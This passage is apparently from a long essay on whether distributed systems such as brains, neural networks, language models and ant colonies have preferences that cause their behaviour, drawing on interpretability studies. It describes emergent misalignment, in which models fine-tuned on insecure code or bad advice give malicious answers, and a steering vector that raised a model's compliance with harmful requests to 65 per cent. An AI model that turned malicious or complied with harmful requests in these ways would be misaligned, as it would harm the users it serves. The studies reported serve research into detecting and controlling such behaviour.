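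Experiments that switch off the orbitofrontal cortex have produced conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off its inner part in rats and found no change in how they chose between goods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The method did work, since it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward takes more effort than the one before. By contrast, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, strongly disrupted choices between juices by switching off the outer part in mice. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, think that the region mainly represents how a task is structured, and that animals can do without it when they have experienced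 the values directly. But the rat results should be read with caution because a region, like the chooser's part 2, may contribute to choices that other regions can make without it.

Researchers have found value signals in many other regions. By 2015 they had reported so many that the subtitle of *Representations of Value in the Brain* was "An Embarrassment of Riches?" According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), neurons also represent subjective value in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, and interfering with any of these regions affects decisions. Laurence Hunt and Benjamin Hayden argued in 2017 that choices emerge from similar computations repeated across many regions. On their view, some signs of value in the brain are by-products of this process, and no region computes value as such.

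Recordings from the whole brain fit the idea that many regions take part in a decision. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice. The mice turned a wheel to move a pattern on a screen and earned a reward for turning it the right way. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, and responses to the reward were also widespread. However, these decisions had a correct answer that depended mainly on what the mouse saw, so they reveal little about how a brain makes choices based on preference. A signal could also appear throughout the brain but affect the choice in only a few regions.

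Hayden and Niv deny that the brain normally assigns each option a number on a common scale. Even if they are right, that would not establish the fourth position. A person might still have a stable ranking without such numbers, and if changing whatever produces the ranking changed the person's choices, an interventionist would count it as a cause.

### What a bundle of habits cannot predict

The main reply to explanations by parts is that people and animals adapt to new facts in ways a collection of separate habits would not. Reward devaluation, which Abel and Ho describe as a test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, shows this difference. Suppose a monkey has learned that some objects hide peanuts and others hide raisins. An experimenter lets it eat as many peanuts as it likes, then offers it a choice between one object of each kind. Healthy monkeys usually choose the one that hides raisins.

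The monkey can switch away from the peanut objects without first picking one and being disappointed. If it merely had a habit of picking each kind of object, nothing would yet have weakened its habit of picking the peanut ones, so it would keep picking them for a while. A monkey that knows what each object hides and wants whichever food it currently likes better should switch at once. Hayden and Niv's learner with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 would also fail to switch at once if the third action's juice lost its appeal, because it stores no record of which juice each action brings.

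Someone who thinks the parts do the explaining could say that the monkey has another habit, triggered by a full stomach, of avoiding whatever it has just eaten. This might explain the choice in a familiar situation, but they would need another habit for each new way an outcome could lose its value. Shard theory has a better answer, because a shard can itself be directed at a goal. The baby's juice shard supports any plan that the baby expects to lead to juice, so if someone moves the pouch, the shard supports a different plan. Reward devaluation therefore counts against a bundle of habits, but not against several competing goals.

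Abel and Ho add that the stage at which the parts combine matters. They imagine a rat whose goal in one situation is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the big cheese is four metres straight ahead, the blue one is two metres ahead and two to the left, and the pink one is two metres ahead and two to the right. The best route bends left for the first goal and right for the second. The average of the two routes goes straight ahead and misses both small cheeses by two metres.

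If the rat combined the goals first, it would walk to one small cheese, across to the other and then on to the big one. Abel and Ho write the point as

π\*_A ⊕ π\*_B ≠ π\*_(A⊕B),

where π\* is the best behaviour for a goal and ⊕ combines two things. So anyone who knew only what the rat does when it has each goal separately could not work out what it would do with both by averaging those behaviours.

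But this doesn't require a single goal that no part contains. Suppose one part gives a point to every route that passes the blue cheese, and another gives a point to every route that passes the pink one. If each part selected only its highest-scoring route, and the rat took one of these or their average, it would miss at least one small cheese. If both parts scored all the routes, the route past both cheeses would get two points and win, provided the penalty for the extra walking was less than a point. The three-part chooser works this second way, since every part scores every option before the system acts.

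Adding up scores is not always enough, though. Abel and Ho report a theorem that reward functions which score each step of behaviour separately cannot capture some ways of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable. For example, suppose someone chooses a left sock and then a right sock, each black or white, and wants them to match. One part scores the left sock and another scores the right. The two matching pairs contain the same four socks as the two mismatched pairs, so their scores have the same sum. The matching pairs therefore can't both score higher than both mismatched ones. To explain why this person's socks always match, one has to mention something that depends on both choices together, which neither part's scores do.

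### When the two levels compete

An explanation that cites a system's parts competes with one that cites the preference of the whole when the two predict different behaviour in the same case. The chooser picks B when part 3 is inactive, which refutes the claim that it prefers A in every situation, and an account of the parts does better. For the monkey, an account of what it wants does better, because its switch to raisins refutes the claim that it has only a habit for each object. Neither result settles what explains the behaviour of other systems.

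A supporter of the fourth position might accept this but insist that, where both accounts fit, only the parts explain the behaviour. But the parts in these theories also have preferences. Part 1 ranks A above B above C, and the juice shard favours plans with juice in them. Each could itself consist of smaller parts, such as thousands of neurons. If having parts prevented the whole system's preference from explaining anything, it would also prevent part 1's from doing so. Minsky avoids the regress by going down to agents too simple to want anything. But if two monkeys whose brains differ in detail both switch to raisins after a meal of peanuts, it would be hard to see at that level what they have in common.

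In other cases, the two accounts answer different questions about the same event. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* describes what a monkey's brain needs to pass the devaluation test. The amygdala is essential while the value of the food is changing, but the monkey can choose without it afterwards. The orbitofrontal cortex is also necessary, and the two regions have to interact. We can explain why the monkey reached for the raisin object by saying that it had eaten enough peanuts and wanted raisins, but this doesn't explain why losing the amygdala would have prevented the switch only if the loss came before the meal.

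## Can a distributed preference be found and changed on its own?

Ramsey and colleagues argued that networks like theirs have no separate beliefs or desires, though they conceded that a hidden but separable code would undermine their case. Researchers can now look for such codes, because they can read and alter every activation in a trained network. If they can find a preference that many units store together, and change it without disturbing the rest of the system, they have a strong case for calling it a cause of behaviour. If every such change disturbs everything else, the eliminativist argument regains much of its force.

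Changing how much the three-part chooser values A will affect every comparison with A, so the question is whether it also affects preferences unrelated to A.

Geometry shows when researchers can avoid this. Suppose that two linear probes read a network's liking for maths tasks and its liking for poetry tasks. Each probe's weights define a direction of length 1 in the space of activations, *m* for maths and *p* for poetry. Adding *m* to the activations raises the maths reading by 1 and the poetry reading by *m* · *p*, which measures how closely the directions align. If *m* · *p* is 0.6, the poetry reading rises by an unwanted 0.6. Adding *m* − 0.6*p* instead raises the maths reading by 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 and leaves the poetry reading unchanged.

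The same correction works for any number of likings, unless the maths direction is a combination of the other directions. A researcher who knows *m* but not *p*, however, will disturb the liking for poetry and may never notice.

### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find and change a network's goals. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 3.5 million adjustable numbers, to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in the top right-hand part of the maze. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right-hand corner.

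Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, supervised the work, and the results fit the theory quite well. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after allowing for the number of steps to reach it, so the sight of nearby cheese seemed to activate the goal.

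About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. In eleven of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these eleven channels, the researchers replaced the activations in them with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the network's moves mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

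Setting one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a high value often sent the network to the matching spot in the maze. The edit didn't always work, but the network didn't always go to real cheese either. In small mazes, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all eleven scored 0.695 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how readily the network headed to a chosen square. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network were probably responding to its location too.

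The goal was distributed and redundant, and researchers could still redirect it. But they seem to have changed something more like a belief than a preference. If someone tells Tony that Pizza Vesuvio has moved across town, he will walk to a different address, but his taste in pizza will stay the same. In much the same way, a false signal about where the cheese is redirects the network without changing its preference for cheese.

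Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but often the effect was the same as hiding the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top right-hand corner made the network more likely to go there. Doing both at once produced both effects, which is some evidence that the two goals are separable. But adding the cheese vector didn't make the network more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it less likely to go to the corner. If a variable recorded how much the network valued a goal, changing it should affect behaviour in both directions, unless it was already near its limit.

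### A preference vector in a language model

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for something closer to a value. They offered two language models, Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a choice between two tasks at a time. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, competition maths and harmful requests, such as how to bribe officials. The researchers estimated a utility for each task from the models' choices and then fitted a linear probe,

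*û* = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the model's activations around the end of the user's message, before it replies, and *û* is the predicted utility. They call the weights *w* the preference vector.

On tasks not used in the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. It was still 0.83 and 0.87 when the researchers left a whole topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on that topic. A probe may do well just by recognising what a task is about. To check for this, the researchers fitted another probe to the output of a separate model that only encodes text, and it did worse than the probes on Gemma and Qwen.

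Cases where the task stays the same and the preference changes are more telling. When the researchers added "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt, the probe's readings for tasks about cheese shifted in line with the models' choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. They also tried prompts with conflicting preferences, such as a love of cheese and a dislike of maths, followed by a maths problem about cheese. The prompt did not specify how to weigh the two, but the readings still tracked the resulting preferences. In another test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, which described either a fascination with some subject or a dislike of it. The task about that subject ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma.

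To find out whether the vector affects choices, the researchers added it to Gemma's activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At a strength of 6 per cent of the activations' usual size, this moved the probability of Gemma choosing the first task to about 0.99. Reversing the signs moved it to about 0.01. Random directions had no effect. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results for these 150 pairs of tasks, so the exact size of the effect needs confirming on new pairs.

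They also have tentative evidence about how Gemma makes the choice. Steering worked best in layers 17 to 26, on the words of the tasks. In a separate experiment, they ran the same pair of tasks in the opposite order and copied over the activations from the marker at the end of the user's message. This often reversed the choice, but only in slightly later layers, mainly 28 to 34. Gemma may evaluate the tasks as it reads them, then store its choice at the end of the message, where later layers use it. This would be part of a mechanistic explanation.

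Steering changes how Gemma treats one task on one occasion. It doesn't change the model's lasting tendency to prefer maths to poetry, which depends on its weights. In Ramsey and colleagues' terms, the researchers have found and changed a preference that the model is using, but not the disposition that remains when the preference isn't in use. The vector may also represent something broader than preference, because the probe gave true statements higher scores than false ones on both models.

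### The same vector under other personas

The same vector is useful for several personas with very different preferences. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and gave each a reply that fulfilled it. Under Gemma's default persona, a helpful assistant, the probe scored the harmful exchanges 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones on average. When the prompt described an evil character who enjoys cruelty, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The probe on the text encoder still scored them lower under the evil prompt, so the change of sign doesn't seem to come from the wording alone. On Qwen the gap shrank towards zero but didn't reverse.

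The researchers also tested how well the assistant's probe predicted the choices of six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so if the probe had tracked only what the assistant likes, its predictions should have correlated negatively with the evil persona's utilities. Instead, the correlation was +0.24. This is weak, but in all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest.

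Steering with the assistant's vector moved the six personas' choices from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. It could also make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which is evidence against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

The vector therefore seems to work like a scale that several personas share, though each persona places different tasks near the top. In the chooser, someone could replace all nine scores and keep the circuit that adds them up. Someone who found that circuit would learn that the chooser compares totals, but not which option it prefers. Similarly, a persona's distinctive values must lie partly in whatever determines where each task falls on the scale, and Gilg and colleagues did not isolate that.

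Some people suspect that a single agent with its own preferences lies behind all of a model's personas. If the assistant were that agent, the predictions of a probe trained on one persona and tested on another might shift towards the assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no special shift towards the assistant. After they allowed for the preferences of the training and test personas, the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's, and resembled two other personas' preferences about as much as the assistant's. They found no clear sign of a persona-independent preference. This is good evidence that the assistant is not the hidden agent, but weaker evidence that there is no hidden agent, because such an agent's preferences need not resemble those of any persona tested.

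Personas do not always share a preference scale. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen (trained it further on a small set of examples) to be a sadist, which put the persona into its weights. The assistant's probe then correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe at +0.05 with the assistant's. In a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the default probe carried over to fine-tuned characters to some extent. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may have room to keep their personas' preferences apart. If so, the shared scale could be specific to small models, or to personas that come from prompts.

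### An agent's map of its surroundings

As with Tony and Vincent, a system's preferences should be easier to infer after reading its beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

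The researchers then trained a small neural network to decode what was in each square from the model's activations. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and on one size of grid it reached 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. It decoded walls poorly, but its positions for the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map was harder to decode and the model's next move was easier to decode.

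Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. A model that moves the wrong way because its map puts the goal in the wrong place may still be pursuing the goal. Overall, though, more of its moves were optimal on the real grid (about 87 per cent, averaged across grid sizes) than on the decoded map (82.5 per cent). Some mistakes will also be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance, so 57.9 per cent probably overstates how many the map explains.

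When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. When two routes were equally short and one went past a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. They used probes to locate the goal set by the prompt, but didn't probe for this apparent preference for keys.

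They also tried to change the model's move by copying in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Doing this at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, while doing it at every layer always did. The information could be read from one layer, but changing it there had no effect, perhaps because other layers held copies. Changing it at every layer comes close to giving the model a different grid, so it does little to isolate one belief.

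### When narrow training changes many preferences

Training is the usual way to change a model's preferences permanently, but it can change far more than intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions, and in 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose, did not have this effect.

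Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, a model that had learned to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning, which tells a model only how well each answer scores, had the same effect. A score carries much less information than a worked example, so Wang and colleagues think the training may draw on something already present in the model.

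To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a few directions from a stock of 2.1 million. They picked out the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and steered the model with each. Ten controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it largely suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made up to 62 per cent of aligned models' answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models close to normal.

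These results seem at first to support Ramsey and colleagues. When someone tries to change just the model's preference about code, its preferences about money, medicine and politics change as well. The change spreads much as it did in the network that learned about chimpanzees and onions.

But a value, by definition, bears on many choices. If a kind person turned cruel, we would expect their advice about cars and money to get worse together, and we wouldn't conclude that they had no desires. Perhaps the training changed one general value or character rather than many separate preferences. The educational control supports this reading, because much the same code had a different effect when its purpose was harmless. The finding that one direction can switch the malicious behaviour on and off supports it too. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some of Wang and colleagues'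 models.

On this reading, the persona is at least roughly functionally discrete, but each preference within it may not be. In a relevant experiment, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one as dangerously reckless and one as carefully cautious. Since the words were identical, the differences in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Even before any harmful training, these differences lay along much the same few directions in four unrelated subjects.

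Nadaf then removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad examples. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in the training examples, which it did learn when the directions were left in place. This is the best evidence here that a narrow preference can depend on the same state as a broad one.

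This evidence still comes from one model, and that model did not reproduce Betley and colleagues' original contrast. Nadaf's model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. That supports the same conclusion, though other training methods might succeed. The usual effects of training also don't rule out changing one preference alone through some other intervention.

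The same research weakens Ramsey and colleagues' second argument, that networks storing the same item have nothing in common that a science could describe. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit? (2026)* reports that separately fine-tuned models have similar misalignment directions, and that activations from three shared places in one model can partly replace those in another. Nadaf's fine-tuned models also shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 by chance. However, they all started from the same model, so they would naturally have more in common than networks that different people trained from scratch.

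### What probing and steering can miss

An accurate probe may detect something that the system doesn't use. Olah's probe for "red" worked perfectly on a code with no feature for red, and Qwen is a real example. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted Qwen's utilities slightly better than Gemma's, yet steering along the preference vector moved Qwen's choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. Much stronger steering hardly increased the effect. The trial used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen processes different inputs through different parts of its network, which may make it harder to steer. Still, the probe results alone couldn't have shown which model would respond to steering.

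Even on Gemma, where steering works, the model's choices don't seem to depend on the vector. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the activations, 98 to 99 per cent of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them, between 4 and 25 per cent. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that many other directions also carry the choice. They also mention that removing any single direction might be too small a change to matter, but the larger effect of removing random directions counts against this.

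The vector is enough to change Gemma's choices, but Gemma can choose without it. Like Alice's desire to send email, the vector may have a backup, so removing one direction is a poor test. Other directions predicted utilities almost as well on similar tasks, though only the original direction worked well on new topics. The researchers would have to remove several directions together to find out what the preference depends on.

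Steering can also push a network into states that it never reaches by itself. When Gilg and colleagues steered all of Gemma's activations during open-ended questions, at most 4 per cent of its answers were incoherent at strengths up to 0.05, but 97 per cent were at 0.10. A network might still write fluently in a highly abnormal state. At the weaker strengths, Gemma's ratings of its own willingness to help, on a scale of 1 to 10, ranged from 0 to 12. Mini and colleagues avoided part of this problem by copying activations from other mazes, because each set of values had occurred in a real run. But the copied values might never occur alongside the new maze's other activations.

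Side effects are harder to assess because researchers usually check only a few of them, though Gilg and colleagues checked more than most. Adding the preference vector throughout raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from zero to 65 per cent, and subtracting it made the model refuse 30 per cent of harmless ones. They also gave Gemma business documents in which someone was doing something unethical, such as tipping off a friend about a takeover, along with harmless versions. When they subtracted the vector from one passage in the harmless versions, Gemma raised imaginary ethical problems 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they subtracted it from a neutral passage of similar length. The vector therefore affected more than choices between tasks, although its effects were local to one part of the text.

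Whether these are side effects is debatable. If Gemma refuses harmful tasks partly because it disfavours them, making it favour them more should reduce its refusals. Inventing ethical problems in a harmless document is harder to explain by the same preference, though it might follow from a more negative view of what the document describes. Researchers can count side effects only if they say beforehand which behaviours changing the preference should affect.

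### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would begin with one preference, such as a liking for maths tasks, and a list of what should change with it. Researchers would record the model's choices among thousands of other tasks, along with its factual answers, skills and refusals. They would repeat these measurements without intervening, to see how much the results vary on their own.

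Next, they would search the model's activations for a variable that tracks the liking for maths, using only some of the data. They could then run the model with two biographies that differ only in whether the person loves or hates maths, and copy the variable's value from one run to the other, which keeps it within its normal range. If the variable carries the preference, the model's choices about maths should change as much as they did when the biography changed, and everything not on the list should change no more than it does between ordinary repeats. Altering the other activations while holding the variable fixed should not change the choices about maths. The researchers would also look for backup variables that carry the same preference and remove them all at once.

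The copied variable might only pass on information from the biography, just as the edits in the maze network seem to have passed on a false location for the cheese. So the researchers would repeat the experiment with models that like or dislike maths because of training, with no biography in the prompt. They would also try to change the weights so that the new preference lasts.

If this worked for many preferences in several models, distributed preferences could be as discrete as everyday explanations require, and Ramsey and colleagues would be wrong about those models. If it worked only for whole personas, a persona's general outlook could explain what a model does, but its narrower preferences would not be separate causes. If changing one preference always changed others, however carefully the researchers corrected for overlap, it would be much harder to claim that any one preference explained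 a particular choice.

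## When do interacting parts add up to one ranking?

The three-part chooser ranks A over C over B because it adds its parts' scores. Suppose an engineer keeps all nine scores but replaces the adding circuit with a vote. The chooser now compares two options at a time, and each part votes for the one it scores higher. Parts 1 and 3 vote for A over B, parts 1 and 2 for B over C, and parts 2 and 3 for C over A. Every option beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other, so the chooser as a whole has no ranking.

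The rule for combining the scores removes the ranking, since the scores are spread over the parts exactly as before. Under addition, A leads B by two points, B trails C by one and C trails A by one. These leads must sum to zero (2 − 1 − 1) because going round the loop adds each option's total once and subtracts it once. Under the vote, A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by one vote, so the leads sum to three, and no assignment of one number to each option could produce them.

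If the engineer offers all three options as a knockout, the order of the contests decides the winner. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. An observer who saw only the first order might say the system prefers C, and would predict its choices perfectly until someone changed the order. A trader could also exploit the cycle by charging the system a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A again. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) warns that a counterparty could extract money this way from anyone who lets a language model with cyclic choices trade for them.

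### Condorcet, Arrow and Harsanyi

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If three parts each take one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in eighteen, produce a cycle. Giving the parts unequal numbers of votes doesn't remove the chooser's cycle unless one part has at least half the votes.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Preferences about room temperature are often like this. Someone who likes a cool room will usually prefer a mild one to a hot one. When all the voters' preferences follow this pattern, nobody ranks the middle of three options last. In the chooser, part 1 ranks C last, part 2 ranks A last and part 3 ranks B last, so no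 option can be in the middle.

Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, proved in 1951 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn the parts' rankings into a ranking for the whole, and set four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings the parts have.
- If every part ranks one option above another, so does the whole.
- How the whole ranks two options depends only on how the parts rank those two.
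- No single part decides every comparison regardless of the others.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the adding chooser, because the chooser uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Doubling part 1's scores put B above C for the whole system, although no part's ranking had changed. Economists are wary of adding up different people's preferences in this way, because they have no agreed scale for comparing how strongly two people want something. But the chooser's scores might be voltages, which a circuit can add. The theorem therefore allows a brain or a network to have a single ranking. It shows only that a system that ignores how highly its parts score each option can't guarantee a single ranking without giving up another of the theorem's conditions.

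John Harsanyi found conditions in 1955 under which the whole *must* add. Suppose that the parts and the whole all have preferences among gambles that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that whenever every part is indifferent between two gambles, the whole is too. Then the utility of the whole is a weighted sum of the utilities of the parts,

*W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + *w*₃*U*₃ + *c*,

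where *c* is a constant. If the whole also prefers whatever makes some part better off and none worse off, the weights are positive.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole system already has one ranking, so it doesn't explain how the system comes to have one. A system can also have a stable preference that breaks the theorem's conditions. Suppose Vince wants a week in the mountains and Margie wants a week by the sea. Their family is indifferent between the two, but would rather toss a coin than choose either outright, because a toss seems fair. In any weighted sum of Vince's and Margie's utilities, the toss is worth the average of the two holidays, so the family would have to be indifferent to it as well. Yet the family's preference for the toss is predictable and could explain why they keep a coin by the door.

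### Potential functions

Parts can also behave like a single agent without voting or pooling their scores. Suppose two flatmates split their electricity bill equally, and each has a heater that gives its owner warmth worth 4 and adds 6 to the bill. Turning on a heater gains its owner 4 − 3 = 1, whatever the other does. Both therefore turn theirs on, and each ends up with 4 − 6 = −2, when each would have had 0 with both heaters off.

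Let *P* be the number of heaters that are on. Whenever one flatmate flips a switch, the change in that person's payoff equals the change in *P*. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley called such a quantity a potential in 1996. In general, if only part *i* changes what it does,

*u*ᵢ(after) − *u*ᵢ(before) = *P*(after) − *P*(before),

where *u*ᵢ is the payoff to part *i*. If the parts change one at a time, and only when they gain by it, *P* rises with every change. With a finite number of arrangements, the changes must eventually stop, at a point where no single part can raise *P* any further. The parts then act as if they were maximising *P*, even if none of them keeps track of it.

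Both flatmates would rather have no heaters on, but the flat returns to two whenever someone switches one off, so an observer might conclude that it prefers having more on. This apparent preference is the reverse of one that all the flat's parts share. A weighted sum of the parts' preferences with positive weights could not produce such a reversal.

Many systems have no potential. Suppose two flatmates share a flat with two rooms, and one wants to be in the same room as the other, who wants to be alone. Whoever is unhappy moves, which makes the other unhappy, and after four moves they are back where they started. Each move benefited the person who made it, so the gains round the loop do not sum to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved that a potential exists exactly when the gains round every such loop sum to zero, as the leads between options do when the chooser adds its scores.

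### Whether settling into a state is preferring it

The physicist John Hopfield described a network in 1982 that behaves much like the flat. Each unit is either 1 or −1. To update, a unit multiplies each neighbour's state by the strength of the link between them and adds up the results. It then becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its state if the sum is zero. For three units, the network's energy is

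*E* = −(*w*₁₂*s*₁*s*₂ + *w*₁₃*s*₁*s*₃ + *w*₂₃*s*₂*s*₃),

where *s* is a unit's state and *w* the strength of a link. Because every link works equally in both directions, the energy falls whenever a unit changes its state, so the energy with its sign reversed is a potential.

To store the pattern (1, 1, −1), a designer sets each link to the product of the two states it connects, which gives 1 for the link between units 1 and 2 and −1 for the other two links. The pattern has an energy of −3, and flipping any one unit raises the energy to +1. The flipped unit's inputs then sum to 2 in the direction of its old state, so it flips back. The other two units' inputs sum to zero, so they stay as they are, and the network returns to the pattern.

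The pattern is stored in all the links together. If the designer cuts the link between units 1 and 2, the pattern still has the lowest energy, now −2, and the network still recovers when someone flips unit 1 or unit 2. It may not recover when someone flips unit 3, which has both remaining links. If unit 3 updates first, the network recovers. If unit 1 or 2 updates first, that unit changes to fit unit 3's new value, and the network ends up in the mirror image of the pattern, (−1, −1, 1). The mirror image has the same energy as the pattern, with or without the cut, so energy alone doesn't determine where the network settles.

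The network's return to the pattern after a disturbance isn't enough to show that it prefers the pattern, since a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom. A better test is whether the network finds another route to low energy when something blocks its usual one, as the traveller found a bus when her line flooded. Suppose someone holds unit 1 of the intact network at −1. Flipping the other two units would take the network to the mirror image, with an energy of −3. But both units receive zero input, so neither flips, and the energy stays at +1. The network has a stable state, but it doesn't find another route to low energy.

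Settling into a stable state may still be part of how a system acts on a preference. In a different network, each unit could stand for an option, with an input that reflects how attractive the option is and links that suppress its rivals, so that the network would settle with one option active. We would be justified in saying the network has a preference if the winner changed in an orderly way as the inputs and available options changed, which one stable state can't show.

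### Ant colonies and honeybee swarms

*Temnothorax* ants live in small cavities, and a colony whose nest is destroyed has to choose another. A scout that finds a good enough site goes back to recruit a nestmate, who may recruit others. Once enough ants have gathered at the site, the colony starts to move in. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes work by Nigel Franks and colleagues, who found that colonies rank sites on several attributes. In some circumstances, colonies choose as if by a weighted sum of those attributes, which is hard even for people.

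Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported in 2011 that colonies choose more consistently than single ants. They tested both with decoys. Suppose one nest is darker, another has a smaller entrance, and ants like both features. A decoy is a third nest that is clearly worse than one of these but not clearly worse than the other. It shouldn't affect the choice between the original two, but it often does for animals that compare options directly. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises later findings that lone ants are susceptible to decoys and choose badly when there are too many options, while colonies have neither problem. Colonies also did better than single ants at a hard perceptual task, though single ants did better at an easy one.

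This is probably because many ants in a colony know about only one of the sites, so they can't make the comparisons that a decoy distorts. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) used mathematical models and simulations to show that the colony can choose well if each scout recruits to a site that exceeds her own threshold and otherwise keeps searching. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* adds that single ants can compare sites, although a colony's decisions don't require them to.

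A small example shows how such a rule produces a ranking. Five ants have thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and accept any nest whose quality is at least that high. Four of them accept a nest of quality 7 and three accept a nest of quality 5, so the colony favours the better nest even though each ant only accepts or rejects. The number of ants that accept a nest never falls as its quality rises. Because each nest has one such number, as each option does in the adding chooser, cycles are impossible. If all five ants had a threshold of 4, they would all accept both nests, and the colony could not tell the two apart. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that colonies of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, use varied thresholds in this way, and they suggest that neurons, which also either respond or don't, could do the same.

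The timing of decisions fits this account too. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, describe two models. Having two options should slow an animal down if it weighs them against each other, but not if it evaluates them separately and takes whichever is ready first. According to the summary in the acorn ant study, a single ant takes longer to choose between two similar nests than between two different ones, whereas a colony takes less time.

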